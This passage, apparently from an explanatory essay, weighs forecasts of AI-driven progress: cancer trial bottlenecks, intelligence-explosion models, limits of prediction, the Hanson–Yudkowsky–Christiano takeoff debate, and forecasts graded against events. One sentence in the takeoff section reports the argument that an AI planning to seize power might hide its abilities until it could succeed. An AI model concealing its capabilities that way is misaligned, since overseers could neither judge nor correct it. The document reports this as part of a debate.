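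*Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a discussion on LessWrong, contains the opposite objection, that he expects too little. Amodei seems to assume that AI will remain only a bit smarter than the smartest humans for five to ten years, and the critic sees no reason why it should stop there. Amodei addresses this in a footnote to the essay, where he says that AI probably will help build more powerful AI, but that this will matter less than people imagine because extra intelligence brings diminishing returns. The pipeline figures support him, since a superintelligence might choose a better drug than a Nobel Prize winner would but would have to wait just as long for results in patients.

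Transformer reports that Amodei conceded in August 2026 that AI companies, including his own, had not yet delivered on their big promises to benefit the world. He added that the way to convince people was "actually curing cancer".

### Ways round slow trials

Amodei's main answer to slow trials is better drugs. The average cancer drug extends life by a few months, and it takes a large trial to distinguish such a small benefit from chance. By the usual statistical standards, the number of patients needed in each of two groups is roughly

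n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of patients who survive with the old treatment and the new one. The factor of 7.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% risk of reporting one that doesn't exist. If a drug raises one-year survival from 50% to 55%, each group needs about 1,560 patients. If it raises survival to 90%, about 17 are enough.

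A hospital can enrol 34 patients much faster than 3,120, so if a drug cured a deadly cancer, a trial could show it in little more than a year. But such a small trial would miss many dangers. If a side effect harms one patient in a hundred, there is an 84% chance that none of the 17 people taking the drug will have it. Regulators might accept that risk for patients who would otherwise die within months, and keep watching for side effects after approval. They would be less willing to accept it for a drug that healthy people take for decades.

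Ruxandra Teslo, a geneticist who writes about drug development, objects that Amodei confuses a trial's chance of success with its speed. Her example in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* is osteoporosis. Rats are an unusually good model of the disease, so researchers can tell in advance which drugs are likely to work, and 83.7% of its Phase III trials succeed, compared with an average of 57.8%. But fractures are rare even among people at high risk, so a trial still has to follow 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years, at a cost of $500 million to $1 billion. Only two osteoporosis drugs remain in late-stage development.

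Her example shows that a trial can be long even when success is nearly certain, but it applies more to preventing disease than to curing it. In a cancer that kills half of patients within a year, the outcome that matters comes quickly. Amodei, however, is especially excited about drugs that stop cancers before they grow, and these would be harder to test quickly. If one person in 200 would develop a certain cancer each year, 1,000 untreated people would have only about five cases a year, so even a perfect preventive drug would need a large or long trial.

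Trials can be shorter when they use surrogate endpoints, which are early measurements, such as tumour shrinkage, that stand in for outcomes such as survival. Teslo reports that the FDA relies on them in about 92% of approvals for blood cancers, compared with about half for solid tumours, and that blood cancers attract 112% more private research money. Each year cut from the time to market is estimated to raise research investment by 7% to 23%, so faster trials would lead to more drugs as well as earlier ones.

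AI could help find new surrogates by looking for patterns across many trials. But a tumour can shrink without the patient living longer, so researchers have to check each surrogate against what eventually happened to patients. Establishing bone density as a surrogate in osteoporosis trials took 12 years. Teslo blames the delay on scattered data, weak funding and a slow official process rather than the science, which suggests reform could save much of that time. Researchers would still have to run new trials at the usual speed if there were no past trials of a surrogate to draw on.

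Simulation is central to Hassabis's plans at DeepMind. He told Manyika that he has dreamed for more than twenty years of a virtual cell realistic enough for experiments, which could perhaps run orders of magnitude faster than in a laboratory. The work might progress from pairs of molecules to a chain of reactions, then to a simple cell such as yeast. Scientists would explore ideas on the computer and use the laboratory only to confirm them. This could save years before trials begin, but a yeast cell has no immune system, blood supply or organs, all of which affect how a cancer responds to a drug.

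If simulations of whole patients became good enough, they might replace some trials. The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2026) argues that regulators should accept such evidence only from models that researchers have tested against real patients' outcomes, not just against other models. That would still require trials first, but one set could support predictions about many later drugs.

Companies could also run more trials at once. Amodei believes that running many experiments in parallel could make up for much of the delay in each one. But patients, unlike copies of an AI system, are in limited supply. If companies tested ten times as many drugs for a rare cancer, they would compete for the same patients, and enrolment would take longer than the 16 months it takes now. Drugs with large effects would ease this problem because each trial would need fewer patients.

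Governments can remove some of the remaining delay. In Australia, most early trials can start once an ethics committee approves them and the company notifies the regulator. People in the industry told Teslo that this gets drugs to the first patients about twice as fast as in the United States, where the FDA also reviews the plan. She wants more of these early trials because they would provide the human data that AI systems lack.

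Amodei puts more emphasis on drug approval. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that he called for reforms to let the FDA approve AI-discovered drugs faster. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), he expects many highly effective treatments to appear "out of the blue". Regulators could prepare for them now with little downside, since a drug with a small effect would still need a large trial.

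### Is biology short of intelligence or of data?

Javorsky denies that a lack of intelligence is what holds back cancer treatment. In her essay, she cites estimates that medical knowledge doubled every 50 years in the 1950s and every 73 days by 2020. Over the same decades, the number of new drugs approved each year stayed roughly flat. She argues that the world already has more brilliant scientists than it can provide with laboratories, so a data centre full of artificial ones would not help much.

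The 73-day figure is a poor measure of understanding. It implies five doublings a year, or a 32-fold increase, and nobody's understanding of cancer grows that fast. It must mostly reflect the volume of papers and data. More information without more cures shows that information alone isn't enough, but a better ability to interpret it might still help. CRISPR was in the literature for decades before anyone worked out how to use it.

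Her point about laboratories is stronger, though it can also support the other side. If laboratory time is scarce, choosing the right experiment becomes more valuable. A system that picked experiments twice as likely to succeed would double the useful results from the same laboratories. Doubling would be the limit if half of the experiments already succeeded, but 97 of every 100 cancer drugs fail in trials, which leaves much more room for better choices.

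Javorsky also argues that AI excels where it has complete rules or plentiful data, and that biology offers neither. In the Center for Humane Technology interview *Why Superintelligence Won't Cure Cancer*, she says that nobody could simulate even a minute of a human body from the laws of physics, even with the whole Earth covered in computer chips. That limit doesn't rule out Hassabis's virtual cell, which, like AlphaFold, could learn patterns from measurements instead of calculating the motion of every atom, if the measurements existed.

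For cancer, suitable data mostly don't exist. Transformer points out that cancer research has no counterpart to the collection of protein structures used to train AlphaFold. Measuring what is inside a cell kills it, so researchers can't watch the same tumour cells evolve in a patient. Old records are messy and often leave out things that turned out to matter. Trey Ideker, who leads a US government programme on matching cancer treatments to patients, told Fortune that cancer research has only as much data as hospitals are able and willing to share. He expects AI to match nearly every patient to the best existing treatment by about 2030, but would bet against it designing new drugs for individual resistant tumours by then.

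Amodei replies that AI will act as a "virtual biologist" that designs experiments, directs people or robots to carry them out, and invents better ways to measure. This answers the objection that AI can only analyse existing data, but it doesn't mean new data will arrive quickly. Jacob Kimmel, who runs a company that studies ageing, told Transformer that robots still struggle with laboratory work because it requires many small decisions and a delicate touch. People could do this work instead, but the number of trained people would then limit how fast it could be done.

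David Ricks, the chief executive of the drug company Eli Lilly, says today's general models are trained on human language, "not on the language of chemistry, physics, and biology", and so are not particularly good at solving problems in those fields. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus quotes him in *F Cancer*, a response to Javorsky's essay. Marcus agrees with much of the essay but thinks she underrates the value of better algorithms. In his view, beating cancer will take deeper forms of AI that can reason about biology, as well as changes in how companies develop and test drugs.

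Ricks's criticism doesn't apply to specialised systems such as AlphaFold, and developers could also train general models on biological data. Marcus supports his case with an analysis in which 92% of drugs that worked in animals had toxicity problems in people. That is almost the same as the share of drugs that fail in trials for any reason, so the figure probably includes many that were safe but didn't work. Even so, it shows that success in animals is weak evidence that a drug will succeed in people.

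Some obstacles would remain even with perfect biological knowledge. Javorsky gives the example of tanespimycin, a drug that was hard to make and whose patent was about to expire, so further trials were difficult to justify financially. She also compares the $540 billion she expects private investors to spend building superintelligence in 2026 with the $7.2 billion budget of the US National Cancer Institute. A small part of the private money would pay for a lot of the data that both sides say AI needs, though investors might not otherwise have spent it on cancer research.

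Phase II results are the most direct test of this dispute so far, because a safe, well-designed drug can still fail there if its makers misunderstood the disease. AI-enabled projects have done no better than others at this stage. Roland reports that most of them used AI to design a molecule for a known target, and that fewer used it to find the target. If AI gets better at explaining disease, as optimists expect, Phase II success rates should rise well before anyone can count the cures.

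## What could lie beyond human achievement

People who predict that AI will achieve things beyond human reach may mean things people can describe but can't do, things nobody can describe in advance, or things that happen too fast to follow. AI has already proved theorems that people had stated but couldn't prove. How much further it could go is very uncertain. One estimate is that better software and chips could multiply effective compute by 10¹⁸ before reaching physical limits. But even a perfectly intelligent system could not forecast the weather for a particular day next year.

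### Three meanings of "unimaginable"

People set some goals that are beyond their present ability, even though they know what success would look like. A cure for most cancers is one example, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis was another until November 2026.

In MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), Yudkowsky gives an example of a solution that is hard to recognise from its design. Someone in 1517 who saw the design for an air conditioner couldn't tell that it would cool a house, because nobody yet knew how the pressure of a gas affects its temperature. They would have had to build it and feel the cold air.

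Urban's staircase implies the much stronger claim that no explanation would help. The air conditioner example doesn't support this, because a good teacher could have explained the missing law to someone in 1517.

An AI's speed can put its achievements beyond human reach even when people could understand each one. If a mathematician needed a week to understand each of the 372 results that Aaronson counted in OpenAI's October release, working through them all would take about seven years.

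### A century in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse imagine all the discoveries of 1925 to 2025 arriving in the ten years after 1925. In their scenario, the first nonstop flight across the Pacific happens in late 1925, and people walk on the Moon in mid-1929. The first atomic bomb test comes about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours instead of 13 days. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that if he and the others had been forced to decide within 24 hours, they would probably have taken a much riskier course.

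Human thought would not speed up along with the technology. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to living through the real century with everyone awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

They expect something like this because AI research effort is growing much faster than human research effort, which rises by about 4% a year. Each year, the cost of running AI at a given level of ability falls about tenfold, and the hardware available to run it grows about 2.5-fold. If companies used both gains to run more copies, the AI workforce would grow 25-fold a year, an increase of 2,400%, or 600 times the human rate.

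This growth hardly matters while AI does little of the world's research. But at 25-fold a year, an AI workforce contributing 1% as much as human researchers would catch up with them in about 17 months, and a year later it would contribute 25 times as much. MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI will probably match human research effort within two decades, and perhaps well within one.

Fitting a century of progress into a decade takes much more than ten times the effort, because ideas get harder to find and researchers duplicate each other's work. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that total research effort would have to grow about 600-fold over the decade. A simpler calculation gives about 500-fold. To keep progress steady for a century as ideas get harder to find, research effort has to grow 4% a year, or about 50-fold in total. Making the same progress ten times as fast takes another tenfold increase,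 assuming that doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress.

In their conservative scenario, training runs stop growing once AI matches human researchers, and AI does not set off a software explosion. AI research effort still grows about fivefold a year, or ten million-fold in a decade. To allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment, they raise the increase needed for a century of progress in a decade to 10,000-fold, which still leaves a thousandfold margin. They conclude that such progress is more likely than not.

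The allowance for experiments is the weakest part of this argument. If thinking can't replace experiments, a thousandfold margin of thinking doesn't help. In the earlier model of AI research, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, even unlimited labour could at most double research effort. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that AI researchers could spend the equivalent of millions of years choosing the most useful experiments, get more out of old data, and replace some experiments with simulations.

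Kelly (2017) objects in *The AI Cargo Cult* that a simulation can run faster than the real thing only by leaving something out, and that testing the simulation against reality takes as long as ever. AlphaFold leaves out most of the physics of protein folding and is still very useful, but it relied on decades of measurements.

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect progress to speed up most in fields that rely on reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics, computer science and computational biology. They expect a smaller speedup in particle physics and drug development, where experiments are slow or expensive. They think this unevenness would not prevent a century of progress overall, because the overall rate is an average across fields. If half of all fields advanced 19 times as fast as now and the other half no faster, the average would be ten times as fast.

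The slower half would make only ten years of progress in that decade. If it included medicine, patients would benefit little from the compressed century. An average also leaves out how much fields depend on each other. A cancer drug needs both computational biology and clinical trials, so very fast progress in the first can't make up for slow progress in the second.

### From software to chips and factories

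If software improvements ran out, AI could still advance through better chips and more of them. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, writing for Forethought, describe three types of intelligence explosion that differ in how much of this work AI does. In an "AI-technology" explosion, AI also does the research at companies such as Nvidia, which designs AI chips, TSMC, which manufactures them, and ASML, which builds the machines that print their circuits. In a "full-stack" explosion, robots also mine the materials and build and run the factories.

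| Type of explosion | Work that AI does | Chance that progress accelerates | Possible growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | AI research | About 50% | 10¹²-fold |
| AI-technology | AI research and chip research | About 75% | 10¹⁸-fold |
| Full-stack | All of the above, plus chip production | About 90% | 10²³-fold, or 10³²-fold using all the Sun's energy |

The chances in the table are rough judgements, and they assume that AI has already taken over all the work in the second column. They increase with each row because each loop adds to the ones before it.

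Forethought expects AI to take over software research first. Chip research depends more on physical experiments and on knowledge that experts pass on to apprentices. Chip production also needs capable robots. MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote in 2025 that general-purpose robots were about as dexterous as "an extremely drunk person" but were improving rapidly.

The later loops are also slower. Factories can start printing a new chip design within weeks, but producing enough chips to matter takes much longer. Nvidia's revenue from AI chips has doubled about once a year, so Forethought estimates that it takes about a year to make as many chips as already exist. New factories take even longer to build.

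AI could shorten all these delays. To gauge the theoretical limit for chip production, Forethought considers how fast living things reproduce. A pair of fruit flies could become about 200 adults in eight days, doubling the total amount of fly brain almost every day. Computer chips might take longer to make because, unlike a fly's brain, they need to run whatever software they are given. Forethought thinks a doubling time of days is conceivable for software and chip production, but says it is hard to know whether chip technology could improve that fast.

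MacAskill and Moorhouse think output in ordinary industry could double every few years or even months once robots do nearly all the work. Today, the main limit on growth is that more machines need more people to operate them. Robots that could build and operate other robots would remove that limit.

Forethought considers three courses plausible:

- In the gradual scenario, neither software nor chip research can keep progress accelerating. A full-stack explosion starts at about the pace of 2020 to 2024 and speeds up as industry grows.
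- In the bumpy scenario, software improves about a thousandfold in a rapid explosion and then slows down. Further progress waits for better chips and new factories.
- In the rapid scenario, software improves at least a millionfold within months. The resulting AI then shortens the delays in chip research and production.

In recent years, a thousandfold increase in effective compute has improved AI about as much as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. On that basis, the software explosion in the bumpy scenario would amount to one such step. Whether that would be enough for achievements beyond human reach depends on how good AI is when the explosion starts. In the first two scenarios, Forethought expects significantly superhuman AI only after long delays and a large expansion of industry.

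### How much room is left

Ord points out that an intelligence explosion could stop long before it reached the limits of intelligence itself, although discussions often assume it would continue that far. He also points out that different explosions could end at different levels. One possible ceiling is the current type of hardware. Forethought estimates that chips could become about 100 times as efficient within the current approach and about a million times as efficient near the physical limit.

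The physical limit, known as Landauer's limit, is the minimum heat that a computer must release when it erases one bit of information:

E = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy, and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature this comes to about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A computer that avoided erasing information could in principle use less.

There is no such formula for software. Forethought assumes that the first AI as good as top human experts will take about 10²⁹ calculations to train. It estimates that a human brain uses about 10²⁴ to learn, so AI could become 100,000 times as efficient by matching the brain. Forethought then allows for a further ten-million-fold improvement beyond that, with very wide uncertainty. The two factors multiply to give the trillionfold figure in the table. The larger one depends on how far the brain is from the best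 possible learner, which nobody knows.

Neural networks might also fall well short of the best possible algorithms. In that case, developers would eventually need a different approach, and finding one could take an unpredictable amount of time. Ord adds that an explosion could stall earlier because of limitations in the AI that starts it, or because the systems become too large and complex to keep improving.

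Missing data could also limit what AI can achieve. Much knowledge is hard to put into words or depends on context, so it rarely appears in training data. Ord suggests that even with unlimited effective compute, AI could remain weak in fields with no clean automatic way to score its work. If so, a trillionfold gain in efficiency would not make AI superhuman at everything.

Energy leaves a lot of room for growth. Human energy use equals about 0.01% of the sunlight that reaches Earth, and MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that capturing the sunlight on less than 2% of the oceans or deserts would provide 100 times as much energy as humans use now. But heat could eventually become a problem. If fusion plants produced half as much power as the sunlight falling on Earth, the planet would warm by tens of degrees, and energy use is only about 12 doublings from that level. Growth could continue in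 space, since the galaxy has about 200 billion stars, but spreading to other stars would be slow.

Even the best possible reasoner, with all the resources it wanted, would have limits. It would need experiments to learn some facts. It could lose an unfair game, such as chess against a strong player if it had to start without a queen. Some events would remain too hard to predict.

### How far prediction can go

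In a chaotic system such as the weather, small errors grow rapidly. Suppose the errors in a forecast double every two days. Measuring today's weather 1,000 times more precisely offsets about ten doublings, so the forecast stays useful for about 20 more days. Extending the forecast by a year would require measurements about 10⁵⁵ times more precise. More intelligence can improve the forecasting method, but it can't supply those measurements.

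In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Sotala sees no reason to think people are close to the limits of what intelligence can achieve, though he agrees that those limits are real. Some other writers conclude that intelligence beyond the human level would bring little advantage. Sotala treats expertise as the ability to predict which actions will achieve a goal. He draws on research showing that people become reliable experts in fields with stable patterns and quick, clear feedback, such as weather forecasting, chess and mathematics. Stock brokers, court judges and intelligence analysts generally don't become reliable.

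A field can also become more predictable. Weather forecasting depended largely on guesswork until meteorologists developed better theories. A more capable AI might likewise find patterns, where they exist, in fields that seem unpredictable to people.

Sotala's best evidence comes from the Good Judgment Project, a contest to forecast world events. Its most accurate participants, called superforecasters, predicted events 300 days ahead better than the others predicted events 100 days ahead. On a scale where 0 is perfect and random guessing scores 0.5, superforecasters averaged 0.25 in the first year, compared with 0.37 for the others. By the end of the second year, they had improved to 0.07. Most had no special knowledge of the subjects, and they probably didn't consider vastly more factors than everyone else.

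The contest shows that ordinary forecasters are well below the limit, but not how far the limit is above the best forecasters. Even good forecasters do little better than chance on political events three to five years ahead. As an extreme case, Sotala repeats a question from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein: how would the twentieth century have gone if Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been born female? The century would clearly have been very different, but there seems to be no way to know how.

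AI could have several advantages over superforecasters. When people imagine how a situation will develop, they usually track only about three causes and six steps, whereas computer models can include thousands of variables. AI could also investigate many possibilities at once. Human brains face constraints that don't apply to computers, such as the size of the birth canal and the amount of energy the body can spare. Sotala thinks it would be a coincidence if the benefits of intelligence ran out at exactly the level those constraints allow.

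He also thinks AI could learn a lot without waiting for new events. Chess players study old games by predicting each move and then checking what the grandmaster played. AI could do the same with videos, forums and scientific papers. This works only for questions that the records already answer, so a new drug would still need a trial.

An agent can achieve some goals without a long forecast. An air conditioner keeps a room at 20 degrees by measuring the temperature and correcting it, without predicting next month's weather. A superintelligence could handle many unpredictable situations the same way, as long as it could act quickly enough and its mistakes were reversible.

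### Is intelligence a single scale?

Kelly thinks "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase, because intelligence consists of many separate abilities. A squirrel can remember the locations of several thousand acorns for years, which no person could do, but nobody would call it smarter. He argues that every ability has a limit and that improving one usually means sacrificing another, so no single machine will do everything better than people. He expects a growing variety of unfamiliar minds, more like the burst of new animals in the Cambrian period than a nuclear explosion.

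The AI researcher François Chollet made a related argument in *The impossibility of intelligence explosion* (2017), which Yudkowsky quotes at length in his reply. Chollet wrote that there is "no such thing as 'general' intelligence". He argued that humans are good at the problems of being human, just as an octopus is good at the problems of being an octopus. He cited the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no method of solving problems beats random guessing when averaged over all possible problems.

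Yudkowsky replied that most of those possible problems contain no patterns at all, while the real world is full of them. He illustrated this with Laplace's rule for predicting an unfamiliar coin. After M heads and N tails, the rule gives the probability of heads on the next toss as

(M + 1) ÷ (M + N + 2)

Laplace's rule estimates the chance that a coin will land heads as (heads + 1) ÷ (flips + 2). After 150 heads and 75 tails, the estimate is 151 ÷ 227, or about 67%. A program that always answers 73% is ideal for a coin that lands heads 73% of the time and poor for most others. Laplace's rule soon does almost as well on that coin, and it adapts to any other. Neither method works on every sequence, but Laplace's rule is clearly more general. Humans are more general than octopuses in the same sense, since humans can learn to work on the Moon.

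In the interview *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, Chollet accepted that self-improving systems are real, but he also objected that improving one part of a system makes another part the bottleneck. This is a reason to expect slower progress, whether or not intelligence is a single scale.

In 2019 François Chollet proposed defining intelligence as the ability to learn a wide variety of skills efficiently. Ord explains that this means judging ability relative to the data, compute and built-in knowledge used to acquire it. By that definition, a model that became superhuman at a thousand tasks through enormous amounts of training might be no more intelligent than before.

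AI that was far better than people at mathematics, engineering, biology and persuasion would transform the world whether or not those abilities formed a single scale of intelligence. The abilities could also be spread across many machines. Kelly accepts that AI systems will exceed people in many ways, and that machines as a group already outdo human bodies, although no single machine does everything better. If a company can run hundreds of specialised systems together, the collection could be better than people at nearly everything.

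Specialised chess programs are still far better at chess than general language models, which gives some support to Kelly's rule that a general system can't outperform a specialised one. But the rule has not held in mathematics, where Gemini did better at the International Mathematical Olympiad than DeepMind's earlier specialised systems.

Kelly also asks why the limit of intelligence couldn't be the human level. In chess, at least, the limit is clearly higher. His argument works better against precise comparisons, such as Urban's machine that is 170,000 times more intelligent than a human, because that number has no definite meaning without an agreed scale.

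### Which claims can be tested

Some predictions about the third step are easy to test, while others could never fail whatever happened.

| Claim | Possible test |
|---|---|
| AI will help cut cancer deaths by 95% | Count deaths and find out which treatments caused the fall |
| Effective compute will double every few days | Measure how much compute is needed to match earlier models |
| AI will make a century of progress in ten years | Agree in advance on what counts as a century of progress |
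| AI will produce working designs that experts can't recognise as good | Record experts' judgements before building the designs |
| AI will someday do things nobody can imagine | None without a deadline and a way to recognise success |
| People could never understand what a superintelligence does | Good explanations could disprove it, but failed ones couldn't prove it |
| Intelligence can rise without end | None, because any observed rise is finite |

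The claim that a century of progress could happen in a decade is the hardest of the testable claims to make precise, because progress in mathematics and medicine has no common unit. Someone could instead publish a list of achievements that experts would normally expect by 2125 and count how many arrive within ten years. The list would leave out anything the experts couldn't imagine, so it would test speed better than originality.

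The air conditioner example suggests a test for achievements that people can't recognise in advance. Researchers could give experts a mixture of AI designs and plausible fakes and ask which ones will work. If the experts did no better than chance, but most of the AI designs worked when built, AI would have found solutions that people couldn't identify beforehand. The experts could then study the explanations and try again with new designs. If they did better, that would be evidence that they had only lacked knowledge, like the person in 1517.

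Past discoveries can also test originality. Hassabis proposes giving a system only what people knew in 1910 and seeing whether it can come up with general relativity. Almost nobody then could have described the theory, but physicists today could easily check the system's answer. Researchers could repeat the test with other dates and discoveries, as long as they kept all later knowledge out of the training data.

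## Sudden or gradual: predictions against the record

Several companies have built AI systems of similar strength, and those systems have improved step by step, much as people who expected gradual change predicted. But some results came years earlier than most forecasts, and some in mathematics came decades earlier. The world economy has not yet grown fast enough to test either side's main prediction. Even an ideal observer might need half a year or more to tell the start of an intelligence explosion from steady exponential growth.

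### One leap or many inventions

In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated the future of AI on a blog. Hanson expected something like the Industrial Revolution, with many people inventing many technologies over decades or centuries, each building on earlier ones, as gears led to steam engines and steam engines to railways. Yudkowsky expected one system to pull ahead. Once researchers had built roughly human-like AI, extra compute and the AI's own abilities would quickly make it superintelligent. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* gives his timescale as a few hours to a few years, depending on the starting point.

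Hanson also thought that the first such AIs would be human brains copied onto computers. This now looks unlikely, because machine learning has advanced much faster than brain copying. His argument for gradual change doesn't depend on it, and Paul Christiano later made a new version of that argument.

How people should prepare depends on whether change is sudden or gradual. If it is gradual, they can study weaker systems before stronger ones arrive, and the outcome depends on many companies and governments. If it is sudden, there may be little warning, and whoever builds the first of the stronger systems could control it alone.

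### Christiano's test

Christiano turned the gradual view into a prediction about world output, the total value of the goods and services the world produces. He predicted that output would double over some complete four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. He likewise expected an eight-year doubling before a two-year doubling. World output now doubles about every 25 years.

| Time for output to double | Growth per year |
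|---|---|
| 25 years (today) | 2.8% |
| 8 years | 9% |
| 4 years | 19% |
| 2 years | 41% |
| 1 year | 100% |

People call this view "slow takeoff", but the takeoff it predicts is slow only compared with the one Yudkowsky predicts. If successive doublings took eight, four, two and one years, output would grow 16-fold in 15 years, growth that would take a century at today's pace. The four-year doubling could even start with ordinary growth, since two years at 3% followed by two at 37% would double output, and the one-year doubling could begin straight afterwards. Christiano gives about a one-in-three chance to a fast takeoff, which would come with even less warning.

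His main argument is that before anyone builds an extremely capable AI, someone will build a slightly less capable one, which will already be very useful. Companies would put it to work, and the economy would speed up. He likewise expects AI that is mediocre at improving AI to come before AI that is great at it.

Yudkowsky accepts that there are always precursors but denies that they have to matter much. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a transcript of their exchange, he gives the example of the first nuclear reactor to sustain a chain reaction, which had an almost-working version about an hour earlier. He also argues that the evolutionary steps from monkeys to chimpanzees and from chimpanzees to humans each roughly quadrupled the number of neurons, but only the second led to spaceships.

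Christiano replies that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for their ability to invent things, so a small change could release a lot of unused potential. AI companies, by contrast, try to make their systems useful and would be unlikely to overlook an easy tenfold improvement. Yudkowsky answers that humans were not selected for building reactors either, yet whatever made them better at chipping stone axes was general enough for that too. Human evolution shows that such a leap is possible in principle, but it gives little evidence of how likely one is when thousands of engineers are looking for every smaller gain along the way.

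Yudkowsky expects world output to stay on its usual trend until an AI abruptly ends the world. One reason he gives is that regulation would limit AI's effect on output. For example, an AI might design a vaccine in an hour instead of a day, but he argues that design time is no longer what delays vaccines. Another reason is that an AI planning to seize power might hide its abilities until it could succeed.

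Both men therefore expect fairly ordinary growth at first, and their predictions diverge only as AI becomes much more powerful. Several years of extraordinary growth would count against Yudkowsky's prediction, and a one-year doubling without an earlier four-year doubling would refute Christiano's. In Yudkowsky's scenario, however, nobody would be alive to observe that result.

### Many companies and many steps

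The leading AI systems have mostly stayed close together in ability. In October 2026 the testing company Artificial Analysis scored Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, at 55 on its index of model ability. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) reports that leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all scored 53, and that only another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5.5, beat Kimi. The two companies that proved VP ≠ VNP released their proofs on the same day. This pattern looks more like Hanson's picture than like one system leaving the rest behind.

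The gap can also widen quickly. In November, Artificial Analysis gave Anthropic's newer Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 65, according to its page *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. Public scores also leave out the stronger models that companies have not released, and an intelligence explosion would begin with those.

Abilities have risen by steps as well. The newsletter Understanding AI lists METR's time horizons for successive models.

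| Model | Release | Length of task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

Each step multiplied the length by between 4 and 10, with smaller steps in between. GPT-5.2, for instance, reached about half the length that Claude Opus 4.6 reached two months later. None of these increases resembles a jump from seconds to months.

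Yudkowsky argues that smooth progress, like the trend in this chart, can still have sudden effects. If an AI's IQ tripled every year, the rise from 5 to 15 would lead to a paper in a minor journal, and the rise from 66 to 200 would transform society. A steady rise in time horizons therefore can't rule out a sudden effect on the world, because nobody knows what task length AI would have to reach to cause one.

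The record on self-improvement so far fits Christiano's predictions better. AI appears to have roughly doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic while people still direct most of the research, as one would expect if AI were mediocre at improving itself. Christiano also attributed AlphaGo's sudden rise to the earlier neglect of computer Go, whereas AI research is crowded and well funded.

### Results that came early

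Gradual progress can still be much faster than people expect. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and the leaders of AI companies were mostly a little too optimistic. Todd, who writes about AI and had taken part in a forecasting panel, included his own mistakes.

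| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark | 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030 (Todd) | 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's time horizon at 80% reliability | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
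| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open mathematics problem | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |

Todd's benchmark forecasts were higher than most of the panel's, so most panelists missed by more. Only his revenue forecast may prove too high. He expected the leading companies' revenue to reach $225 billion by the end of 2026.

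He gives two reasons for his errors. First, AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. The faster trend continued. Second, he misjudged how benchmark scores rise. At the low end of the scale, a climb from 2% to 4% is equivalent to a climb from 4% to 8%, not from 4% to 6%. Neither error involves a sudden leap, and extending the recent trend would have produced better predictions.

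Mathematics is harder to explain that way. The researchers whose median forecast was 2054 gave their answers in December 2024, 21 months before OpenAI's model solved the Navier–Stokes problem. Todd had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027, because he expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights. Instead, AI systems solved hundreds of other open problems by October. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few who had predicted this, in July 2025, and Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". A seemingly modest rise in ability had enabled AI systems to solve a whole class of problems. This is the kind of threshold Yudkowsky describes, though only within mathematics.

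Well-known predictions have also overestimated the speed of progress. As of August 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five prominent forecasts and counted only one as correct, that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Radiologists did not become obsolete, AI did not write 90% of code or become smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and AI agents did not join the workforce that year in the way predicted.

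The two scorecards are compatible. The Ledger selects the most prominent claims, while Todd mostly scored numerical forecasts from panels and surveys. The failed claims also tend to concern jobs and AI's overall ability, whereas many of the forecasts that AI exceeded concern tests with clear answers. Some of the failed claims may still come true, but later than predicted. Claude was writing more than 80% of Anthropic's merged code by May 2026, and Todd's rule of thumb is that what company leaders promise within six months takes six to 18 months.

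### AI 2027 and the AI Futures Model

Most predictions about an intelligence explosion are too vague to grade, but AI 2027 gives dates and numbers for many steps. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published the scenario in April 2025. In it, AI takes over all coding and then advances to superintelligence during 2027.

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own scenario against the first nine months of events. They found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, and later raised that figure to 75%. The table combines their grades with Todd's later revenue comparison.

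| Prediction in AI 2027 | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|
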